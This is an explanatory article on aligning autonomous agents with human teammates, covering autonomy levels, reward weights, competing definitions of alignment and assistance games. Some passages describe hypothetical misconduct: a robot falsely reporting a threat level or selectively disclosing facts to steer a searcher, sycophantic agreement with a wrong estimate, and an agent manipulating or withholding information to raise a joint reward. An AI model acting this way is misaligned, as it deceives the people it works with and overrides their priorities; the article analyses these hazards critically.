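# Alignment of autonomous agents with human teammates, in pairs and in groups

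## What makes an autonomous agent a member of a team

In human-agent teaming, people and autonomous machines work together toward a common goal. The machines include robots that search damaged buildings, drones that photograph targets, and language-model agents that draft a company's budget reports. Roughly, an agent is aligned with its human teammates when it pursues what they want from the task and keeps to their priorities, though researchers define alignment in several competing ways. Alignment matters more for a teammate than for a calculator because teammates act on each other's work and often cannot check it first.

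An autonomous agent is a robot or program that chooses its own actions within a task. A human-agent team consists of at least one person and one agent who depend on each other's work to reach a common goal. A team of one person and one agent is called a dyad, and a team of three or more members is called a group. Interdependence covers every way in which one member's work depends on or affects another's, and some researchers also use it as a framework for designing teams.

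For example, a searcher and a robot might work together through a street of damaged buildings. At each building, the robot scans the walls and doorways, estimates the chance that something inside could hurt a person, and recommends either going in at once or waiting for protective equipment. The searcher decides, goes in, and reports what was there, and the robot uses the report in its next estimate. Although only the searcher gives orders, the two are a dyad because each supplies something the other needs and both work toward finding survivors.

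These definitions come from research on human teams. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report mainly about military uses of AI, adopts psychologists' description of a team as two or more individuals with common goals, assigned roles and interdependence. This description excludes equipment that a soldier relies on, such as a gun, a helmet or a map. It also excludes a group of people who each report separately to an officer and wait for the next order.

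### Automation and autonomy

Most accounts distinguish a possible teammate from tools such as a helmet or a map by its autonomy. Automation does a narrow job under conditions its designers specified in advance, while an autonomous system can adapt to situations they did not foresee and has some authority to direct its own actions. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, illustrate the difference with a pilot. The pilot sets an autopilot's heading much as a passenger picks a floor in a lift, but would probably recoil from a dangerous mission in which a drone replaced the human wingman. The pilot's life depends on the machine in both cases. But the pilot can easily verify what the autopilot does, whereas flying with the drone means giving up control in circumstances nobody planned for.

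The difference is one of degree, and researchers often place it on a ten-level scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts and ignores the person. The experiment in *Teammates Instead of Tools* used some of the levels in between. Each participant monitored four agents that were detecting objects on a mission map. In the "advice" condition (level 4), the agent suggested whether an object was friendly, neutral or hostile, and the person made the identification. In the "consent" condition (level 5), the agent marked the object itself, and the person confirmed or changed the mark. In the "veto" condition (level 7), the agent's decision took effect unless the person changed it.

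A common set of criteria requires an agent to reach level 5 to count as a teammate. Below that level, the machine can narrow down options or suggest one, but it is not free to act. The criteria also require that the members be interdependent in their activities and outcomes, and that the people recognise the agent as holding a distinct role. The searcher's robot is at level 5 because it chooses what to scan, offers its recommendation unprompted, and sends for the equipment once the searcher agrees. If it only returned a suggestion on request, it would be at level 4 and count as a tool.

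That threshold marks a small difference, since the main change between the advice and consent conditions is who enters the mark on the map. The requirement of recognition also adds something that is not a property of the machine. Lyons and colleagues accept this openly, arguing that because machines run algorithms, the line between automation and autonomy lies with the human observer. Social response and autonomy can also occur entirely without each other. Paro, a companion robot shaped like a baby seal, draws social responses from people but has no autonomy, while a warehouse cart may plan its own work and steer around staff without anyone forming a social tie to it.

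### The teams that researchers study

Psychologists have studied military teams, submarine crews and Antarctic expeditions in the field since the 1950s and 1960s, and supplied most of the vocabulary for research on human-agent teams. Human factors, the study of how people work with machines, contributed decades of experiments on pilots and control-room operators. Robotics and computer science contributed the agents and the study of multi-agent systems, in which several programs divide a task. By the early 1990s, a NASA report had described an operator and an intelligent system as a team. Most of the early experiments simulated military or emergency work.

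The range of human-AI teams is now much wider. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 54 experiments from 53 papers using a classification that psychologists had built for human teams. It separates teams largely by how their members depend on each other. In sequential work, one member must act before another can. In reciprocal work, two members go back and forth, and in intensive work, the whole team interacts as a unit. None of the experiments used the fourth kind, pooled work, in which members contribute without interacting. Five types of team accounted for 42 of the 54 experiments.

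| Type of team | Members | Interdependence | Roles | Leadership | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | One person, one AI | Sequential | Different | One member | 18 |
| Ad hoc dependency | Three or more | Intensive | Different | Shared | 11 |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | One person, one AI | Reciprocal | Different | One member | 6 |
| Paired equanimity | One person, one AI | Reciprocal | Interchangeable | Shared | 4 |
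| Group equanimity | Three or more | Intensive | Interchangeable | Shared | 3 |

In a typical assistant experiment, a model proposes a label for a photograph of a dog and the person decides the breed. A standard dependency team flies reconnaissance, with an AI navigator, a human pilot and a human photographer. In the paired type, a person and an AI play on the same side in the video game *Rocket League*, and either can take the ball. The searcher and the robot come closest to forced dependency, because the robot has readings that the searcher lacks and they exchange information at every building. In a similar experiment, one of the six on forced dependency, an AI flies a drone over an area to look for hostages, and its human partner can take over the controls.

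Most studies of human-AI teams pair one person with one AI. Hughes and Habli counted 34 papers with this arrangement and seven with two people and one AI. People managed others in 20 experiments and advised in four, while the AI advised in 32 and managed in two. So most experimental findings about human-agent teams concern one person who receives advice and makes the final decision. These findings may not apply to a group with shared leadership. Hughes and Habli think they are unlikely to, but they infer this from differences in team structure and did not compare results across team types. Their search also covered only papers with "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, which leaves out much of the older work on "human-autonomy" teams.

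They also doubt whether the largest type is a team at all. In the 18 assistant experiments, the person could do the whole task alone and usually made the final decision, so it is hard to say how the AI is more than a tool. If a team must have members with unique capabilities who regard each other as teammates, 25 of the 54 experiments do not qualify. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* similarly reserves "teaming" for the most interdependent kind of collaboration that also includes social bonding, and treats co-existence and cooperation as looser forms of contact.

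### Tool or teammate

Some researchers would drop the word "teammate". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2021 that designers could not build machines that matched the image of a perfect teammate, and that users might be "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He prefers names such as supertools, tele-bots and active appliances, which make it clear that the machine serves a person's goals and that the person stays in control.

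The National Academies committee answered him. It conceded that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of good teammates, but thought the term was useful because it gives designers a goal. The committee argued that a person and an AI can meet the definition of a team, and that good teams have habits worth copying, such as members backing each other up when demands change. It also disagreed that every member of a team must be human, since armed forces have long worked with animals. After a block of flats collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, search dogs and drones worked alongside soldiers and police, and neither the dogs nor the drones had to search the way a person would. Team members need not have equal authority, and the committee took it as generally accepted that a human should be in charge, partly because people carry the legal and moral responsibility and partly because they perform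 better when they stay engaged.

The two sides are partly addressing different questions, so both can be right. Shneiderman worries about what people will come to expect, while the committee's reply is mostly about what the members of a team do. In a conceptual paper for the BritCHI 2026 conference, which their German research centre summarises in RC Trust's *Tool or Team-Mate?*, Greta Ontrup, Magdalena Wischnewski and eight co-authors distinguish what a system does and how independently it does it, how people experience it, and what role and responsibilities it ought to have. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. The searcher's robot might do everything a human scout would do, and the searcher might come to feel that it has their back, but it would not follow that the robot could be held responsible for an injury.

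Evidence on how people experience AI colleagues is mixed. According to the 2026 review *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, people often find working with AI less meaningful and motivating than working with another person, and they tend to see the AI as a subordinate. *Cracking the Case Together* (2026) reports that, among people who solved mysteries with an AI, those who perceived it as a teammate or colleague felt more cohesion and conversed more collaboratively. However, these people formed that perception themselves, and an employer may not get the same result by telling staff that an AI is their colleague.

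Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23% reported that their organisation already listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. In an experiment, they then gave managers the same five documents, which contained planted errors, and 20 minutes to review them. One group read that they had produced the drafts themselves with an AI tool, another that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who had reported to them for six months, and a third that they came from a human employee named Alex.

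Across all 813 managers in the final sample, the label made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome. It had an effect only among managers whose organisations already put AI agents on their org charts. For these managers, the "AI employee" label lowered the accuracy of review by about 7 percentage points, or 16% of the level in the AI-tool condition. (The measure combines how many of the planted errors a manager caught with how many of the manager's flags were correct.) Their requests for a further review rose by 22 points, even though the payment scheme penalised needless ones. They also assigned 9 points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI system. The human-employee label produced no comparable fall in accuracy. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* illustrates the shift in blame with one of the researchers'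 interviews. The manager interviewed works at an organisation with an agent named Kevin, where people ask "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" when something goes wrong.

Press accounts stated the finding more broadly than the March 2026 draft supports. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, reported that people caught 18% fewer errors when the work supposedly came from an AI employee, and BCG's summary of Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, gives the same figure for managers in general. If the survey's 23% held in the experiment, the affected subgroup was about 190 people across three conditions. The experiment randomised which label each of them saw, but not whether their organisation had put agents on its chart. Organisations that had done so tend to be larger and are more often in technology or finance. Wiles and colleagues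 checked company size, industry and the managers' own use of AI, and none of these reproduced the pattern. The most likely explanation is that the label makes people check less carefully when they have reason to take it literally.

### Reward functions and policies

Whatever people call the robot, it has to recommend something at each building, so it needs a standard of better and worse. A reward function provides that standard by scoring outcomes, such as finishing the street quickly with nobody hurt, and so defines what a member of the team is trying to achieve. A policy is a rule that determines which action an agent takes in each situation, such as waiting at a particular building.

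Some invented numbers make the connection exact. Suppose the chance of a threat inside a building is 0.3. Meeting the threat without protection costs 10 units of harm, and waiting for the equipment costs 4 units of time. Assume, for simplicity, that the equipment prevents all harm. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight on safety, which leaves 1 − w for time. The reward for any outcome is then the negative of its weighted cost:

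reward = −(w × harm + (1 − w) × time)

Going in at once carries an expected harm of 0.3 × 10 = 3, so its expected cost is 3w. Waiting costs 4(1 − w) for certain. Protection is the better choice when

3w > 4(1 − w), so 7w > 4, so w > 4/7, or about 0.57.

The same comparison gives a policy for every building. A member waits whenever 10pw exceeds 4(1 − w), where p is the chance of a threat. A member who weighs safety and time equally (w = 0.5) waits only when p is above 0.4. One who gives safety more weight (w = 0.7) waits when p is above about 0.17.

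Suppose the searcher's weight is 0.5 and the robot's is 0.7, at a building where p is 0.3. Going in has a loss of 1.5 under the searcher's weights and waiting has a loss of 2, so the searcher should go in. Under the robot's weights, the losses are 2.1 for going in and 1.2 for waiting, so the robot recommends waiting. They choose differently even though they agree about the danger, the delay, and the goal of finding survivors. The searcher cannot tell from the recommendation alone why the robot disagrees, because a robot with exactly the searcher's weights would also recommend waiting if it estimated the chance of a threat from its sensors at 0.45.

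## What it means to be aligned with a teammate

When a robot recommends waiting at a building that a human searcher would enter at once, the two may have different priorities or different estimates of the danger. Most definitions of alignment focus on one of these differences. Some require the agent to pursue the right goals, while others require the teammates to understand the task and each other in compatible ways. A 2026 proposal instead evaluates the team by what its members achieve together over a whole course of work.

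### Values, goals and preferences

Researchers who write about "value alignment" often leave it unclear what should match. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that researchers used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. The review separates the terms by how general they are. Values, such as the safety of human life, are the most abstract. Goals, such as clearing the street by nightfall without an injury, are what someone pursues in a particular situation for the sake of a value. Preferences rank options and outcomes, and can also rank goals and values against each other. The searcher's weight w is a preference of this last kind, because it sets how much safety matters relative to time.

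Teammates can share values and still prefer different options. The searcher (w = 0.5) and the robot (w = 0.7) both value safety and speed but weigh them differently. Matching someone's preferences between particular options can also fail once the situation changes. Suppose the searcher enters a building at once where the chance is 0.3, and the protective equipment then moves closer, so that waiting takes 2 units of time instead of 4. With the same weights, the searcher would now prefer to wait, because waiting loses 1 and going in loses 1.5. A robot that had matched the searcher's weight would now recommend waiting, while one that had only copied the earlier choice would still recommend going in.

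In a team, goal alignment means that the agent pursues what its teammates want from the task and shares their priorities. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for robots with several goals of unequal importance. According to the review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), alignment research more often concerns people in general than the members of a particular team. The review also describes task goals as relatively easy to align and a team's mission and values as harder. How an agent learns its teammate's priorities is a separate problem from what it means to share them.

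McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as an ongoing process in which people and agents identify values, turn them into something an agent can act on, and correct the result as circumstances change. One reason to define it this way is that a care robot may need different priorities with a patient and with a relative, and may have to switch between them in the time it takes to change rooms. But the process can go on for years without producing alignment, so the definition is more useful for designing a team than for deciding whether a given team is aligned today.

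Goal alignment also leaves out beliefs. If a robot and a searcher have exactly the same weights but estimate the danger differently, the robot can still give advice the searcher would reject.

### A shared and current understanding

In a 2026 article in *Nature Electronics*, Dana Kulić and colleagues argue that human-robot teams depend on alignment, by which they mean a shared and up-to-date understanding of three things. CSIRO (2026), the Australian science agency where some of them work, lists these as each teammate's capabilities and limitations, the task and situation, and the members' roles and timing. On this account, the searcher should know that dust degrades the robot's sensors, the robot should know how the searcher is coping, and both should know who opens the next door and when. Two capable teammates can work poorly together if they are wrong about these things. Constant messages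 don't solve the problem, because they add work and distraction.

Teammates' understanding must be compatible but need not be identical. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, point out that members may know different things or even disagree, as long as they understand the differences well enough to coordinate. They also warn that access to the same information does not give people and agents the same basis for action. If a map marks a building as searched and a wall then collapses, the searcher and the robot can both read the map correctly while only one of them realises that the mark is out of date. Their framework draws on two studies of teams and their own work with agents, and they have not yet tested it prospectively.

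Some related definitions give more weight to expectations. Bei Yan of the Stevens School of Business uses "hybrid cognitive alignment" to mean the gradual development of shared expectations about what an AI is for, how people should use it, and when human judgment should take precedence. Stevens News' *For Humans and AI to Work Well together* (2026) reports her view that this alignment emerges as people learn how the system behaves. In contrast, *Measuring Human-AI Alignment as an Early Indicator for Effective Collaboration* (2026) proposes checking an AI teammate's specifications, prompts and constraints against what people expect. A software team could do this with little effort before the agent starts work, but the expectations may be mistaken.

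None of this requires the robot to adopt the searcher's priorities. CSIRO mentions that robots may need to account for a person's priorities, but that could mean just knowing what they are, as a rival team's scout might.

### Good outcomes over a whole interaction

Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, argue that alignment should concern what a person and an AI accomplish together over time. They begin with ordinary preference training, in which people rate or compare a model's outputs and the developer trains the model to produce outputs that people would rate highly. The objective is:

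maximise over π: E[ r̂(x, y) ]

Here x is an input, such as a prompt, drawn from a fixed collection. The policy π produces an output y, and r̂(x, y) is the predicted human rating of that output. The hat marks r̂ as an estimate learned from ratings that people have already given, and people's only role here is to supply those ratings. E is the average over inputs and outputs, and training adjusts π to raise the average predicted rating.

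Their alternative, in slightly simplified notation, is:

maximise over π: E[ Σₜ r*(xₜ, hₜ, aₜ; τₜ) ]

The subscript t counts the steps of the work. At each step, xₜ is the situation, hₜ is what the person does, aₜ is what the agent does, and τₜ is the record of everything that happened before. The reward r* scores the two actions together, given that record. Σₜ adds up the scores for all the steps, and E averages that total over the ways the work might go. Training still adjusts only the agent's policy π, but the score now also depends on the person's actions, which depend partly on what the agent did earlier.

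The record matters because the same output can be helpful at one point and unhelpful at another. In Chen and colleagues' example, a developer first accepts a coding assistant's suggestions quickly, then runs into errors and starts to want explanations and to check the code more carefully. After the assistant has proved reliable again, the developer checks less. Code without an explanation might suit the first and last stages but not the middle one, and a single rating for that output would hide this difference.

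The sum matters because a step that looks worse by itself can improve later ones. Suppose the robot shares the searcher's weight of 0.5 but its sensors misread brick, so it estimates the chance of danger at brick buildings as 0.45 when it is really 0.3. It recommends waiting, the searcher complies, and the loss is 2, whereas going in would have lost 1.5. At the first of five brick buildings, the robot could instead ask the searcher to spend 2 units of time inspecting the wall, which would correct its estimates from then on. The loss at the first building would then be 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 instead of 2, so someone who judged only that exchange would prefer the robot that did not ask. Over all five buildings, however, the inspection lowers the total loss from 5 × 2 = 10 to 2.5 + 4 × 1.5 = 8.5.

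Chen and colleagues propose this as a research direction, drawn partly from a workshop with 70 participants. They report no experiment in which an agent trained this way worked better with people. Replacing r̂ with r* is also difficult, because nobody observes r*, the true reward, directly, and data on long interactions with people are expensive to collect. Developers have already extended preference training from single replies to whole conversations, but Chen and colleagues think these methods still mainly optimise how much people like the conversation.

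A more worrying problem with the objective is that an agent can raise the total by changing the person, whose behaviour helps determine it. The agent might withhold information, or make the person more sceptical than the evidence warrants, because this leads to better results later. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that it makes the subject more important to study. That is a fair reason to do the research, but the definition is still incomplete, because the total can be good even if the person would not have agreed to how the agent achieved it.

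A definition based on joint results is also of little use for pairs without a joint objective. *TUX* (2026) notes that researchers commonly treat agents as aligned when they and people jointly optimise a shared objective, and argues that this misses tacit understanding. In its experiment, a person and an agent placed items under the same headings without explicit shared goals, direct communication or feedback, and the measure was how similar their placements were. Such similarity would at most help a team that has to find survivors.

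### Agreeing on context, progress and route

Team members can agree in one respect and not in another. *Alignment-Process-Outcome* (Li, Zhu and Narechania, 2026) pictures a task as a disc, with the problem at the centre and the possible finished solutions around the rim, and distinguishes three levels of alignment.

Contextual alignment means that the members interpret each other's intentions correctly within the same context. It fails if the searcher calls a building "clear" to mean that no survivors remain, but the robot records that it contains no hazards. Radial alignment means that the members agree on what counts as progress, represented as movement from the centre towards the rim. If the searcher wants to move on and the robot keeps calling for a second search, the work stalls or goes backwards. Angular alignment means that they agree on the direction of travel, which determines which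 of the possible solutions the team reaches. The searcher and the robot might both want to move on but disagree about which side of the street to search first.

Disagreement about the route can be useful because it leads members to explore more than one option. Li and colleagues expect a team aligned at all three levels to advance quickly, but think it may settle too early on a mediocre plan. They derive this from the geometry of the disc, where distance from the centre and direction are independent, rather than from observations of teams. Their argument shows how a team could agree fully and still get a poor result, but not how often this happens.

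### Cases that separate the definitions

Suppose the robot can also enter buildings, and it and the searcher reach a floor with two rooms at the same moment. They have equal weights, both know the layout, and each has time to search one room. If both follow the sensible rule of starting with the nearest room, they search the same one and leave the other unsearched. Making the robot more like the searcher would not help, since they choose the same room because they follow the same rule. A presentation from NASA gives splitting up to search as an example of complementary action towards a shared goal.

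Equal priorities are therefore not enough for alignment in action. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) distinguishes coordination, which includes deciding who does what and in which order, from cooperation, which requires members to put the common goal ahead of their own interests. Drivers coordinate by settling on one side of the road, and they cooperate by keeping to it even when crossing over would get them past the traffic. The searcher and the robot cooperate fully but fail to coordinate. This is a failure of alignment under Kulić and colleagues' definition, which covers roles and timing.

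The same thing happens when members have different roles, even if they share a single reward. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which one player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog. She can remove a wall to show the animal to her partner, Bob, which lowers their reward by 5, or she can signal with a light at no penalty. She can also end the game for a reward of 1. Otherwise, Bob can guess the animal, for a reward of 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess for a reward of 0.5.

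If the players had agreed beforehand what the light meant, they could earn 10 every time. Without an agreement, Bob is as likely to misread the light as to read it correctly, so guessing from it earns 0 on average. Removing the wall earns 10 − 5 = 5. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, recognised that the choice of signal was arbitrary but still chose "light on" for the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated "light on" as the natural signal for the dog. When Hayler and colleagues paired different language models, the average scores fell well below 5.

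Newer systems work much better with unfamiliar partners. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game. On one kitchen layout, agents that had learned by playing with copies of themselves scored 172 with the partner they trained with and 36 with a partner from a separate training run. Chirra and colleagues then asked coding agents to write policies that would work with unfamiliar partners. On the same layout, GPT-6 Astra's policies scored 198 with their own partner and 191 with one from a separate run, and Claude Fable 5.1's scored 200 and 196. The game's reward was the same throughout, so the gain came from choosing strategies that an unfamiliar partner could fit in with. A large gap remained on a layout where partners must work out a convention during the game. There, Claude Opus 5's score fell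 from 209 with its own partner to 120 with one from a separate run. All the partners in these tests were programs, so the scores do not show how well the same policies would work with a person.

Teammates do not need identical reward functions either. A robot rewarded only for the accuracy of its danger estimates could serve the searcher well without weighing safety against time, as long as someone else decided when it should stop scanning, because it would have no reason of its own to stop while survivors waited. What an agent needs to share depends on its role, as *Rationalize* (Dasgupta, Battula and colleagues, 2026) argues for pairs such as teacher and student or judge and advocate. An advocate who adopted the judge's leanings, for example, would be of little use to the judge.

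Suppose the robot predicts the searcher perfectly but keeps its own weight of 0.7. It knows that the searcher goes in whenever the chance of a threat is below 0.4, but under its own weights, waiting is better above about 0.17. If the chance at a building is between those figures, the robot could make the searcher wait by falsely reporting 0.45. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, note that the ability to model another's beliefs and goals supports both cooperation and deception, and that an agent can change someone's decision by choosing what to disclose, even if everything it discloses is true. Accurate prediction is therefore not enough for goal alignment. Coordination doesn't always require a detailed model of the partner, because a simple rule, such as the robot always taking the room on the left, would keep the two from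 colliding. But they do need compatible expectations about who does what wherever their actions affect each other.

Agreement can mislead in another way. Suppose the searcher puts the chance of a threat at 0.1, and the robot agrees despite having good evidence that it is 0.6. At 0.6, going in loses 3 by the searcher's own weights and waiting loses 2, so the robot's agreement leads the searcher to go in against their own priorities. Their stated beliefs match, and the searcher may feel that they are working well together. Mirsky and colleagues call this hazard sycophancy, which reinforces agreement at the expense of useful correction. "Up-to-date" in Kulić and colleagues' definition must therefore imply accuracy, or this robot would meet the definition.

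The outcome of one visit would not reliably expose the robot, because in four cases out of ten the searcher would meet no threat and would save the time spent waiting. Chen and colleagues' objective averages over possible courses of events for this reason. An aligned robot also need not go along with everything the searcher says. McKinlay and colleagues cite work by Milli and others in which agents that supported a person's underlying preferences outperformed obedient ones when the person gave imperfect orders. This advantage depends on the agent identifying those preferences correctly. A robot that is unsure of them can still report its estimate of 0.6 and leave the decision to the searcher.

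### Whose reward the joint reward is

Joint outcomes alone cannot settle all these cases. Collisions, lies and flattery tend to produce bad outcomes, but someone has to decide what counts as bad. The same visit, with the same risk and delay, can count as good teamwork under the searcher's weight of 0.5 and as poor teamwork under the robot's 0.7. The result depends on whose weight is used in r*, which Chen and colleagues' objective takes as given. Their objective therefore does not replace goal alignment, because someone must decide whose goals count before using it to score anything.

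Robotics research has often avoided the question by assuming a shared goal. *M.I.L.E* (2026), an IEEE RO-MAN workshop on misaligned interaction, objects that alignment between people and robots is frequently incomplete, uncertain or changing. A natural reply is that in a pair, the reward should obviously be the human teammate's. For the searcher's robot, this would mean using 0.5.

The reply works for small decisions, such as which side of the street to search first. It is less convincing when the fire service that owns the robot has set the weight at 0.7 because it is accountable for injuries. McKinlay and colleagues argue that an agent almost certainly acts as a proxy for some other person or group, so even a team of two can involve more than two sets of priorities. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen add the interests of the company that provides the AI. Designers could blend these weights into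 a single reward function, which would give the robot a definite policy. But the searcher at the door would hear only "wait", and, as Mirsky and colleagues warn, a single recommendation can conceal whose priorities prevailed.

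## How an agent learns and adopts its teammate's goals

A robot has to learn the searcher's priorities before it can use them. The searcher could state them, but few people know whether their weight on safety is 0.5 or 0.7, and people often misstate what they want. The usual alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's behaviour and works out which reward functions would explain it. For example, if the searcher keeps going straight into buildings where the chance of a threat is 0.3, their weight on safety is probably below 0.57.

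*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two problems with simply observing people and copying their reward functions. First, a robot that copied a person's reward function would want coffee for itself in the morning, when the person would rather it brought them some. Second, an expert at work is often a poor teacher, because someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows where the spare supplies are or what to do if the pot has stayed on the hotplate too long.

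### A reward that only the person knows

Their solution is a game for two players, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. The person and the robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. Together they try to maximise:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, hₜ, aₜ; θ) ]

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, and hₜ and aₜ are the person's and the robot's actions. The discount γ, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less. The hidden part of the reward is θ, which for the searcher would be the weight w. E averages over the ways events might go and the values θ might have. McKinlay and colleagues think the view that alignment means matching objective functions probably came from this paper. In the game itself, the robot has the right objective from the start and lacks only information about it.

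Because the reward is shared, the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though the reward doesn't explicitly include teaching or learning. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each, and a robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to the person and a paperclip 0.49. Working alone, the person would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that expects expert behaviour learns from this only that a paperclip is worth less than 0.5. If it started with no idea of the person's preferences, its best guess for a paperclip's value is now 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that the two are worth the same and makes 50 of each, worth 50. This choice lowers the value of what the person makes by 0.02 but raises the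 value of what the robot makes by 4.1.

Asking can reduce the expected loss for the same reason. Suppose the searcher's weight is either 0.8 or 0.4, with equal probability, and the robot must decide by itself whether to go into a building or send for the protective equipment and wait. The chance of a threat is 0.3. Waiting loses 0.8 if the weight is 0.8 and 2.4 if it is 0.4, an average of 1.6. Going in loses 2.4 or 1.2, an average of 1.8. A searcher making the choice would wait if the weight were 0.8 and go in if it were 0.4, for an average loss of 1.0. This is 0.6 less than the robot's better option, so the robot should ask, or leave the decision to the searcher, whenever doing so adds a loss of less than 0.6. Once the robot is sure of the weight, it calculates no benefit from asking, even if it is sure of the wrong weight.

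Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of policies reduces to planning for a single decision-maker who cannot see part of the situation, and that the robot needs to remember only its current belief about θ. This is much easier than planning for two players with private information in general, but it is still impractical for large tasks. The reduction also assumes that the person and the robot agreed on their policies before they started.

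### Reading an action as a message

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replaced the perfectly rational person with one who usually, but not always, picks the better action. The person is "pedagogic", choosing actions partly for what they will convey to the robot, and the robot is "pragmatic", interpreting the actions with that in mind. In their cooking example, the person wants soup but the robot believes they want salad, so the person waits instead of adding spinach. A "literal" robot, which assumes the person acts as if the robot already knew the recipe, learns too little from this and fails. A pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, and helps make soup.

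With four possible recipes and a fairly rational simulated person, the pragmatic pair cooked the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% for the literal approach. When the simulated person acted much more randomly, the rates fell to 29% and 24%.

In experiments with real people in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), the literal robot inferred people's rewards more accurately than the pragmatic one, probably because people sometimes act literally even when they have a reason to teach. The pragmatic robot does best with a person who is teaching and worst with one who is not, while the literal robot's results vary less.

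Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that a literal robot can leave people with no way to correct it. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot gives A a probability of 0.2. The person wants A and places a block at the side. Someone who wanted B would do the same half the time, so the literal robot's belief in A becomes:

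0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33

B is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If the person had started with the top, the robot would have been certain of B. When the robot's initial belief in A is below one third, nothing the person does can produce A. A pragmatic robot reasons that a person who wanted B would have played on top, because that move makes B certain, so it infers A from a block at the side. Its belief in A goes to 1, and the pair build the right shape.

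They prove that this single round of reasoning is optimal whenever each goal has its own signal and signalling has no drawback for the person. But the pragmatic robot can build the wrong shape for someone who isn't signalling. Suppose 20% of people want A and the other 80% want B. The literal robot always builds B, so it builds the right shape for 80% of people. The pragmatic robot builds the right shape for everyone who signals, but for only 60% of people who act literally, because it fails half of those who want B. It does better than the literal robot only if more than half of people signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the pragmatic robot gives people more control however accurate its model of them is, which is true of those who want A. They tested the method on the block example by calculation, without human participants.

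A person can only teach a robot well if they have some idea of what it currently believes. Earlier pedagogic models assumed that the person knew this. In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the modelled person estimates it instead. The algorithm keeps a set of candidate beliefs and gives more weight to those that would explain what the robot has just done. In two test scenarios, it aligned the person and the robot better than three standard methods did.

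### Larger tasks and real users

Until recently, assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A player builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The pair gains one point for each block correctly placed or removed and loses one for each mistake.

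A standard reinforcement-learning method learned to do almost nothing in this house-building task, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from acting on it. It trains a network to predict the finished house and the player's next action, then uses those predictions to search ahead for a good move. With a simulated player, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert helper saved the player only four or five actions.

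The choice of simulated player also mattered, because those trained purely to earn reward built faster than real people and predicted their behavior badly. Laidlaw and colleagues instead used a model that combined planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 sessions. In a study with real players, the resulting assistant significantly reduced the number of blocks the players had to place or break. Players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They particularly liked how it handled corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

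Laidlaw and colleagues also suggest training language models this way, but they have not tried it. The messages in a conversation would be the actions, and the user's task would be the hidden goal. The score would depend on whether the task was finished, not on whether the user liked the reply, which would encourage the model to ask clarifying questions and look for bugs the user had missed.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) examines the assumption that the two players agree on their policies in advance. It gives efficient algorithms for a person and an assistant to learn near-optimal policies separately, over repeated rounds. The benchmark is a fixed fraction of what the best pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. Because the person also follows an algorithm, the guarantee would apply to real users only if they learned in roughly the same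 way.

In all these games the person learns about the robot only as a means to an end, but Yuan and colleagues made that learning a goal in itself. In their game, a commander directs three robot scouts across an unknown map, and the scouts must balance saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring and collecting resources. Only the commander can see the weights assigned to these goals. The scouts propose moves and explain them, and the commander accepts or rejects each one. The scouts treat accepted proposals as more likely to fit the commander's weights. They also assume that the commander chose this feedback over the alternatives because it would bring their estimate of the weights closer to the true values.

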